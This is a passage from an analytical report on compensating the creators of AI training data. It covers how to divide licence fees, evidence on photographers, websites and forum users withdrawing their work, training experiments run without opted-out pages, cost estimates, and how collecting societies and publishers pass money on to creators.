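A society could skip attribution and divide the money by something it can observe. Suppose it has €1,000 to share among the three songs. A and B are three-minute pop songs with 900,000 and 90,000 streams a year, and C is a six-minute folk song with 10,000. A survey of the AI service's customers finds that 70% of the songs they generate are pop and 30% are folk.

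| Rule | A | B | C | How an owner could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, scaled up to the full €1,000 | €0 | €0 | €1,000 | Buy up similar songs |
| Shapley value | €300 | €300 | €400 | Register copies under other names |
| Equal shares per work | €333 | €333 | €333 | Split one work into several |
| Length | €250 | €250 | €500 | Pad the recording |
| Streams | €900 | €90 | €10 | Buy fake streams |
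| Survey by genre, then equal shares | €350 | €350 | €300 | Label the song as a better-paid genre |

Equal shares and payment by length are the easiest rules to run, and Stim already uses equal shares for its training payments. Paying by streams favours popular works, and popularity is probably a poor guide to what a model learned, but societies have the figures and know how to look for fraud. A survey would direct money towards the kinds of music customers ask for, but it would not follow influence closely. When Han and colleagues grouped generated songs by the training clips that had influenced them, the groups matched genres only a little better than chance.

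The observable rules could also be combined with a measured one. Suppose three labels and one collecting society supply all the music for a model, and a training run costs €100,000. Calculating their four Shapley values by actually retraining takes 16 models. The developer already has two of them, the one trained on everything and the one it started from, so the other 14 would cost €1.4 million. Each label or society could then divide its share among its members by streams or equally. Spending €1.4 million would be sensible for dividing €50 million, but not for dividing the licence fees of a start-up like Songfox.

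## Whether payment or refusal changes the supply of training data

The people who receive a fee care that it is divided fairly, but developers and legislators also want to know what it would buy. If unpaid contributors stop contributing and models get worse as a result, paying them is in developers' own interest. Otherwise, the case for payment rests on fairness and the law.

### Photographers who found their work in a dataset

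The clearest evidence of withdrawal comes from Unsplash, a site where about 360,000 people have posted some six million pictures that anyone can use for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 nature pictures as a dataset that companies could use to train commercial AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or close their accounts.

*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared the 8,298 photographers in the Unsplash dataset with 3,754 others whose pictures met the same criteria but were left out because the database query stopped at 25,000 pictures. Inclusion therefore depended heavily on luck. Before the release, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards, their uploads fell by about 1.1 a month, or 38%, relative to the comparison group.

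Photographers with more at stake reacted more strongly. Those with one picture in the dataset cut their uploads by 22%, and those with several cut them by 45%. People who advertised themselves as available for hire also cut back more than the rest. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion let anyone with a good home computer generate pictures. But among a smaller group who also used Instagram, uploads to Instagram did not fall in the same way, so these photographers seem to have kept taking pictures but stopped giving them to Unsplash.

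The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The photographers in the dataset had been uploading more than twice as many pictures as the comparison group. If everyone had slowed down by a third, the busier group would have lost more pictures a month, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the dataset. A logarithmic version of the analysis, which should be less sensitive to this problem, gives a fall nearer 16%. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%, or about 386,000 over three years, but that figure depends on the larger estimate.

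Nobody offered these photographers money, so the study can't show whether payment would have kept them. They were three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash+, a later programme that pays contributors and forbids AI training on their pictures, but they may have joined for the money, the ban or both. Market prices for images also look too low to persuade many photographers to stay. At the 2 to 4 cents a picture that Freepik has charged, a photographer who stopped uploading 13 pictures a year would have given up at most about 50 cents a year.

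### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can withdraw their text by editing their robots.txt files. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, measured the early withdrawals in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In less than a year, owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and in other major collections. Nearly 45% of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service imposed some restriction, but crawlers don't check those terms.

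Websites were still blocking AI crawlers in September 2025, when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). They found that 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55% of those with a strong record of factual reporting fully blocked it, against 4% of those with a poor record. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites also update their blocks as new AI crawlers appear, while misinformation sites mostly don't.

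Refusal therefore changes both the amount and the mix of web text that remains. In FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general decline in quality. When they scored samples of FineWeb for educational value, the share that passed the usual threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

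Most refusals come too late to protect older pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines an image dataset built from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt. Yet 353,000 of the robots.txt files on the sites in that dataset name the crawler, presumably because the owners added its name after it had copied their pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly found that more than 20% of the older text in FineWeb's educational subset came from domains that now block Common Crawl.

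Some publishers unblock an AI developer's crawlers when it pays for a licence. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have licensing agreements with OpenAI and allow its crawlers while blocking its competitors'. This is the most direct evidence that payment changes supply, although each deal opened the site to only one developer.

A block also works only on crawlers that obey it. In 2025 tests, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did, but text can reach a training set in other ways, such as through pirated copies. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from 34 O'Reilly Media books. GPT-4o scored 82% on paywalled passages, where guessing would score 50%. The sample is small and co-author Tim O'Reilly founded the publisher, but the result suggests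 that a paywall may not have kept the books out of the training data.

### Questions that nobody posts any more

Programmers answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow without pay. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research that found activity on the site fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, mostly among newer users.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions posted between 2020 and 2025 and had an AI model grade 54,600 of them by difficulty. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT and about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from the subjects Stack Overflow had already covered best, where a chatbot trained on the site would be most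 useful.

The decline in questions on Stack Overflow seems to be due more to the speed of chatbots than to protest. A student who once posted a question about Python loops now gets an answer from a chatbot in seconds, and a royalty of a few cents would not bring her back. OpenAI agreed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, but the questions on the site kept shifting towards harder ones through 2025.

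The economist Joshua Gans is more optimistic about sites like this. His 2024 paper, *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models people who contribute because they want a public good to exist. When AI supplies some contributions, people have more reason to make the ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The shift towards advanced questions fits this prediction. The model also implies that a platform that pays for contributions gets less for its money once AI contributes too.

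But a photographer who sells her services isn't mainly trying to create a public good, and a model trained on her pictures may compete with her. Peukert and colleagues cite a study of the art site DeviantArt, where contributors published 22% less after the site added an image generator. Payment might persuade people to share work they now withhold because they resent its use in training, but it will do less to restore contributions that a chatbot has made unnecessary.

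### Training without the missing pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by respecting refusals. They took FineWeb's educational subset and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which left 8% fewer tokens. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other the reduced one.

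The two models did about equally well on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 42.5 with the full collection and 42.8 with the reduced one. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, the average was 42.6. They suggest that other sites had republished much of the news or reported the same facts. Even in the reduced collection, which excluded the *New York Times*, 0.27% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with its articles, about three quarters of the 0.35% in the full collection.

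The model trained on less text was worse at medicine, at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified claims. The researchers took a model that had already been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding back pages from medical sites that had opted out raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. These gains are small, but adding news pages made no consistent difference. This suggests that publishers of specialist medical text may be harder to replace than general newspapers.

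However, the general tests were not very sensitive to what a model had lost, because both models could barely do some of them. On a broad exam with four answers per question, both scored 32%, while guessing would have scored 25%. On another test, with five answers per question, they scored 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it. They performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. A developer can therefore build a decent model without text from people who refuse permission, but would pay nobody for the text, because it is free to use.

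A developer with only eight terabytes of text would eventually run short. That is roughly two trillion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion. Earlier research found that a model can train on the same data four times with little loss of quality, but that would still give the developer's model only about half as much training as Llama 3.

### What models learn from a particular book

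The experiments with missing pages used models that a university or non-profit could afford to train. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models instead, using Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. They chose 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and took up to 100 short passages from each. They then blanked out one name in every passage and asked six models to fill it in.

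Books in Books3 might be better known than other books anyway, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Jia and Nagaraj relied on publication year, because Books3 contains many books from the early 2010s and very few published after 2020. They estimated the effect of being in Books3 from the part of the difference that publication year could explain. This works only if publication year has no other effect on what a model can recall about a book. That assumption is debatable because people may discuss books from some years more than others online, but the results held up when the researchers controlled for the number of reviews.

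A book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 23% and GPT-4o's by 21%. The gain was 7% to 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and there was no gain for a Llama model with 8 billion. These gains are relative to low scores, so GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only about 2.3 percentage points, from around 11%. The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because there are fewer reviews and summaries from which models can learn the same names.

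Jia and Nagaraj conclude that the owners of unusual material should have more bargaining power. The law professor Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in a missing name tests memory, and that a model's memory for names in a novel is almost no evidence of how well it translates, summarises or follows instructions. He is right that the 21% to 23% figure does not measure general ability, and setting a licence fee by it would be a mistake.

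The results fit those of Fan and colleagues, whose model trained without the blocked sites answered slightly fewer questions about *New York Times* articles correctly (27.5% against 28.9%) but did no worse on the general tests. When an owner withdraws a work, the model seems to get worse at answering questions about that work and about anything else that few other people have covered. That matters to a company selling a research assistant for historians, but not to one selling a tool that writes emails.

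### From small models to the frontier

The findings about photographers and website owners don't depend on the size of any model, so they apply to the supply of data for frontier training too. But the evidence is old, as the most recent survey of crawler blocking dates from September 2025 and the Unsplash data ends in 2023.

Small experiments on models may understate what a frontier model would lose if data were withheld. Larger models appear to learn more from individual works. Books3 helped the Llama model with 70 billion parameters but not the one with 8 billion. Fan and colleagues also tested a family of existing models on completing passages from the *New York Times*, and scores rose from 42.8% for the model with half a billion parameters to 63.8% for the one with 7 billion. The amount of training matters too. Adding the medical pages did nothing for scores on the biomedical research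 questions after 100 billion tokens but helped after 1.7 trillion.

On the other hand, a frontier developer trains on far more text, which will contain more copies and retellings of whatever an owner withholds. It can also buy replacements. These studies don't show which effect is stronger. Fan and colleagues leave the question open and recommend that developers respect opt-outs, since doing so barely reduces small models' performance.

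Measuring how much blocked pages affect a frontier model's performance would mean training the model twice, once with the pages and once without. GPT-4's training cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars, and newer models cost more, so only a few companies could run the test. They have little reason to publish the result, because copyright owners would cite a large difference in court, and a small one would lead publishers to ask why the company had copied their pages at all.

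Of the three studies, only the books study tested commercial models, and companies have since replaced all of those models with much stronger ones. Its main lesson, that training on a text improves a model's knowledge of it, probably still holds, but its percentages are probably out of date.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap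 to train.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures to avoid accusations of exaggeration. At ordinary wages, the bill would be much larger. The table shows the total cost of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, at different prices per word.

| Basis | Cost per 1,000 words | Cost of the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour | $2.14 | $24 billion |
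| 500 words an hour at $20 an hour | $40 | $450 billion |
| HarperCollins's price of $5,000 for a 70,000-word book | $71 | $800 billion |
| The 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which cost $32 million for 40 million words | $800 | $9 trillion |

The estimate does not show whether anyone owes such sums. People wrote most of this text for other reasons, and some of them have already earned money from it. A developer needs permission to copy an old forum post but does not need anyone to write it again. The estimate also treats every word as equally useful, whether it comes from a textbook or an advertisement.

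Each developer's bill would be smaller if several shared the cost, since the same text can train any number of models. Ten developers splitting the $24 billion over five years would each pay $480 million a year. Developers paying by the word would also buy fewer words. In the earlier example of 1,000 publishers, half the catalogues gave a model 90% of its value, so a careful buyer might skip most of the rest. Kandpal and Raffel call for research on how to divide a fixed budget between data and computing, which developers have had little need to work out while text was free.

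Public figures on the laboratories' actual spending are incomplete. Publishers' Licensing Services counts $3.2 billion in AI data licensing revenue since 2023, less than a seventh of the lowest estimate in the table. Mercor's revenue from recruiting experts adds about $450 million a year, and several other firms do the same work.

The largest companies could afford a good deal more, but smaller ones could not. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books would cover three years of the $480 million share. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of ten companies' training text with their annual revenue and found that it exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them and 100% for three, though some of those revenues have grown a lot since. They suggest that smaller companies pay royalties, which are due only as a company earns. Mistral's proposed 1.5% levy works this way, but a company would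 need $1.6 trillion in revenue to owe $24 billion.

Paying for old text would not by itself produce new text. To keep new material coming, the money has to reach people who are still producing it and might stop, such as those on the specialist forum that the American proposal for a standard licence was meant to protect. Paying only people like these would cost far less than any figure in the table, though nobody seems to have estimated the amount.

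### New data in place of old archives

Developers have three growing sources of data that don't require licensing an archive: text that models write, conversations with their own users, and work they commission from experts.

Synthetic data is the cheapest to produce in bulk. If a developer keeps training models on the raw output of other models, quality eventually degrades, a problem researchers call model collapse. An expert interviewed in heise online's *AI training with synthetic data* doubts that this will be a big obstacle. He points to AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which used its own successes and mistakes to learn to prove theorems. Both had a reliable way to tell good output from bad, since a game has a winner and a program can check a proof.

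Synthetic data replaces archives best where a computer can check the answers. The owner of 50,000 old algebra exercises has little to sell to a developer whose model can write and check its own exercises. People who can design hard new problems with answers a program can verify have more to sell, and so do reporters with fresh news.

User conversations replace part of what sites like Stack Overflow used to supply. A student who would once have posted a Python question publicly now types it into a chatbot, and she may go on to say whether the answer worked. The chatbot's developer can train on that exchange unless she opts out, and she gets the service but no money. Competitors can't train on it, and the public can't read it for free as it could on a public site. Part of the fall in public contributions is therefore a transfer of data to the companies with the most users.

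Chatbot conversations can also bring text into the training data after its owner has refused to supply it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a newspaper may block OpenAI's training crawler but not the separate one that fetches pages when a user asks for them. If the chatbot quotes an article and OpenAI later trains on the conversation, the article may still end up in the training data. Blocking both crawlers would prevent this, but it would also remove the newspaper from the chatbot's answers.

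Commissioned work is the only substitute that pays individuals, but it can't match the archives in volume. If Mercor spent all its revenue on experts who wrote 500 words an hour for $100, they would produce 2.25 billion words a year, about 0.02% of the text used to train Llama 3. Developers use commissioned work for fine-tuning, which needs far less text.

A programmer who answered Stack Overflow questions for ten years has little to bargain with, because the site has made its own deal with OpenAI. But an AI developer might still pay her by the hour to write new programming problems that today's models get wrong. The better her problems were, the sooner the developer would stop needing more of that kind from her.

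## What reaches the individual contributor

A programmer paid by the hour to write new problems knows what she will earn, but a contributor whose existing work is licensed often doesn't, because the developer's money passes through a publisher, platform, label or collecting society before reaching her.

### Which deals pay creators

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that 7 of the 24 deals they examined pay the original creators, and that the other 17 reward only intermediaries. Their table labels each deal by whether creators get a share, but they give no rule for assigning the labels. It marks eight deals "yes", nine "no", three "unclear", one "partial" and one "variable", and the question doesn't apply to the other two. The count of seven may leave out Anthropic's book settlement, which is marked "yes" but was compensation for piracy, not payment for permission.

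The fraction is therefore uncertain. Nearly half of the 17 deals with a clear yes or no answer on paying creators do pay them. Some of the other deals aren't licences, such as Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica.

Six of the nine deals marked "no" have a reported annual price, and together they bring in at least $230 million a year. Only two of the licences marked "yes" have a reported total, and together they come to about $15 million. The largest sums that reach individuals come from the $1.5 billion settlement and from Mercor's pay to its experts.

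A deal can also bring each contributor very little money. SourceAudio, a music-licensing platform, got $10 million over several years for access to millions of tracks. If there were two million, that would be $5 a track before the platform took its share. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its feed. If Reddit passed on all of it, each of the site's 100 million daily users would get about 60 cents a year.

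### Rightsholders and creators

*A Human Right to AI Remuneration?* by Elena Izyumenko, listed in October 2026 by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), takes on the argument that AI companies must pay for training because creators have a human right to payment. The European Parliament used a version of this argument in March 2026, when it called widespread copyright infringement by AI providers a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights.

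Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value their work helps to produce. According to Rijo, she objects that publishers, labels and studios often hold the economic rights, so stronger copyright may bring them more money without improving creators' pay. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, protects a person's material interests in a work "of which [she or] he is the author". A label that buys a song is not its author. If the label licenses the song to a developer and keeps the whole fee, the songwriter gains nothing.

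Izyumenko also tests two remedies and, according to Rijo, finds a weakness in each. The first is a general levy on AI companies to support culture. The second is a residual right, a small payment that the law reserves for each creator even after they have sold their copyright.

Mistral's proposed fund would pay for new work, so it could miss the people whose old work trained the models. A residual right ties payment more closely to the work, but a publisher can adjust its own terms in response. If a new law gives an author €100 from AI companies, her publisher may cut her advance from €2,000 to €1,900. Making the right impossible to waive doesn't prevent this, because she still receives the €100 but gets a smaller advance. How much she loses depends on her bargaining power, so a famous novelist would probably gain more from the right than a beginner.

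Some creators' groups still prefer a personal right to payment over stronger copyright. Fair Trade Music International's *A New Right of Remuneration for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* (2024), written by the law professor Daniel Gervais, proposes a right that belongs to individual human creators. The law professor Christophe Geiger would replace the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment that goes directly to authors, according to Infojustice. He points to existing European payments of this type, which authors sometimes split evenly with producers. Even half of such a payment would be a large improvement for a reporter whose employer keeps all the money.

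*Remuneration for AI Training* argues that income from AI training would benefit media companies with large archives, while individual journalists might not receive an appropriate share. A newspaper could spend the income on software that does its reporters' jobs. The problem predates AI. Senftleben and Izyumenko describe the same pattern on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube, where streaming revenue has grown but creators often don't benefit.

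### What a collecting society keeps

A collecting society can pay creators directly, after taking its deductions. In 2025 Stim collected SEK 3,068 million and paid out SEK 2,658 million. The difference of SEK 410 million, or 13.4% of revenue, is not the same as Stim's fee.

Stim's *Annual report 2025* gives lower figures. Stim's costs were 10.6% of revenue, about SEK 325 million. It deducted only 7.5%, about SEK 230 million, because it also earns returns on money it holds before paying it out. That leaves roughly SEK 180 million of the gap to explain.

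Much of that is probably the usual delay between collecting and paying. Suppose a society collects 100 one year and 110 the next, deducts 10%, and pays members a year later. In the second year it pays out 90, which is 18% less than it collects that year, although it keeps only 10%. Comparing one year's payouts with the same year's revenue therefore overstates the deductions of a growing society and would understate those of a shrinking one.

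Songwriters can lose more than the 7.5% that Stim deducts. Stim gets 54% of its revenue from abroad, and a foreign society usually deducts its own costs before sending the money on. If the foreign society took 10% and Stim then took 7.5%, about 83% of the original royalty would be left. A songwriter with a publisher also shares that remainder with the publisher.

### Large shares and unclaimed money

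Of Stim's 113,181 members, 78,134 received a payout in 2025, so nearly a third got nothing. Payouts averaged about SEK 34,000 (roughly $3,500) per member paid. A typical songwriter gets less, because the total includes money for publishers and foreign societies and a few successful songs raise the average.

Collecting societies worldwide collected €13.97 billion in 2024 on behalf of more than five million creators, according to CISAC (2025). That is less than €2,800 each before deductions, and the amounts vary widely by profession and region. Music accounted for 90% of the money and literature for less than 2%. Societies in Africa collected €90 million, or 0.6%. If legislators divided a levy on language models in these proportions, musicians would get 90% of it, although such models learn mainly from text. Bot Populi similarly complains that organised rightsholders from richer countries dominate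 the debate, while most people who produce information in poorer countries have no part in it.

Popularity widens the differences within music further. Britain's competition authority reported in 2022 that the top 0.4% of artists accounted for over 60% of streams. A collecting society that divides AI money by streams would reproduce this concentration, whether or not a model learned more from the hits.

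Some royalties never reach the people they are owed to. If a song has four writers and one never registered it, the society can pay the other three but has to hold the fourth share. In 2021, streaming services in the United States transferred $424 million in unmatched royalties to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a new body that collects for songwriters and publishers.

European and American law treat unclaimed royalties differently. Under the EU's 2014 directive, a society normally has nine months after the end of a financial year to pay out what it collected. If it has searched and still can't find the owner three years after the end of that year, its members decide what to do with the money. National law can direct it to social, cultural or educational purposes. The American body must hold unclaimed royalties for at least three years and can then divide them among known owners by market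 share. A publisher with a quarter of the market could receive $250,000 of every unclaimed $1 million, even if it has no connection to the songs. It must pass at least half to its own songwriters, who may not have written those songs either.

Matching works to their owners would be much harder for training data. Stim's pilot mostly avoids the problem by including only works that their owners have registered and approved. A levy on everything publicly available would cover forum posts under invented names and blogs whose authors have died. A broader scheme would leave more money unclaimed, which is one practical argument for Open Future's plan to reserve a fixed share for public knowledge institutions, although these institutions would receive their share even if societies could trace every owner.

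### Sending $10 million down each route

If a developer pays $10 million for works by 10,000 contributors, that is $1,000 each before any splits or deductions. The table shows what would be left on each route, using real rates where they exist. For the society and the levy, it uses Stim's 7.5% deduction. For the levy, it also assumes that 30% goes to public knowledge institutions and that authors and producers split the rest evenly.

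| Route | What comes off | Left for contributors | Average | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence through a publisher that shares evenly, like HarperCollins | 50% | $5 million | $500 | Authors whose publisher makes no deal |
| Licence through an employer or platform that shares nothing | 100% | $0 | $0 | Everyone who made the material |
| Collecting society, creators own all their rights | 7.5% | $9.25 million | $925 | Non-members, and owners it can't trace |
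| Collecting society, publishers take half | 7.5%, then half | $4.63 million | $463 | The same people |
| Union contract with *Le Monde*'s split | 75% | $2.5 million | $250 | Freelancers, and perhaps former staff |
| Data cooperative | $400,000 in running costs | $9.6 million | $960 | Non-members |
| Levy | 30%, then 7.5%, then half | $3.24 million | $324 | Annotators, patients and untraceable owners |
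| Free training | No payment | $0 | $0 | Everyone |

The cooperative comes first only because of a guess that its costs would be $400,000. That figure is scaled up from the $200,000 that the hypothetical diabetes cooperative spent on 5,000 members, and no data cooperative has yet shown what it would deduct from a large AI licence. MIDATA, the best-established data cooperative, would pay contributors nothing as a matter of policy.

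Who owns the rights affects a contributor's payment more than the society's deductions do. A society's costs take $75 from each contributor, while a publisher with a half share takes more than $460. A songwriter who publishes herself therefore receives about twice as much as one who doesn't, even though both belong to the same society. She would receive the least by negotiating alone. If each of the 10,000 contributors signed her own licence and paid a lawyer $1,000 to read it, legal fees would use up the whole $10 million.

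The table also gives every route the same fee, which is its least realistic assumption. A society would have to collect only $5.4 million to match what authors get from a $10 million licence that their publisher splits evenly with them. Large publishers have collected sums of that size, but GEMA has no known AI licensee. The Dutch model GPT-NL puts 50% of its licence revenue into a pool for owners. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, this could be half of "next to nothing" if the model can't compete. If it earned €200,000 in licences, 10,000 owners would share €100,000, or €10 each.

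A levy would raise more but split it among far more people. If Mistral's levy raised €150 million a year, creators would get about €49 million after the same deductions as in the table. If five million people shared that, roughly the number the world's collecting societies represent, each would get less than €10. A European fund would probably have fewer claimants, but even €50 a year each would not make up for the copywriter's lost customers.

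Averages also don't show how a route divides the money among its members. Suppose the society with $9.25 million pays by streams, and its members' popularity is as uneven as that of artists in the British figures. The top 40 people would get $5.55 million, or nearly $139,000 each. The other 9,960 would average $371, and most of them would get less than that. Under the equal shares that Stim uses for training payments, each member would get $925 if all had the same number of works in the licence.

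The union's average is low for a similar reason. If only 2,500 of the 10,000 journalists still worked for the newspaper and the contract covered only them, each would get $1,000, more than any average in the table, but the other 7,500, who wrote most of the archive, would get nothing.
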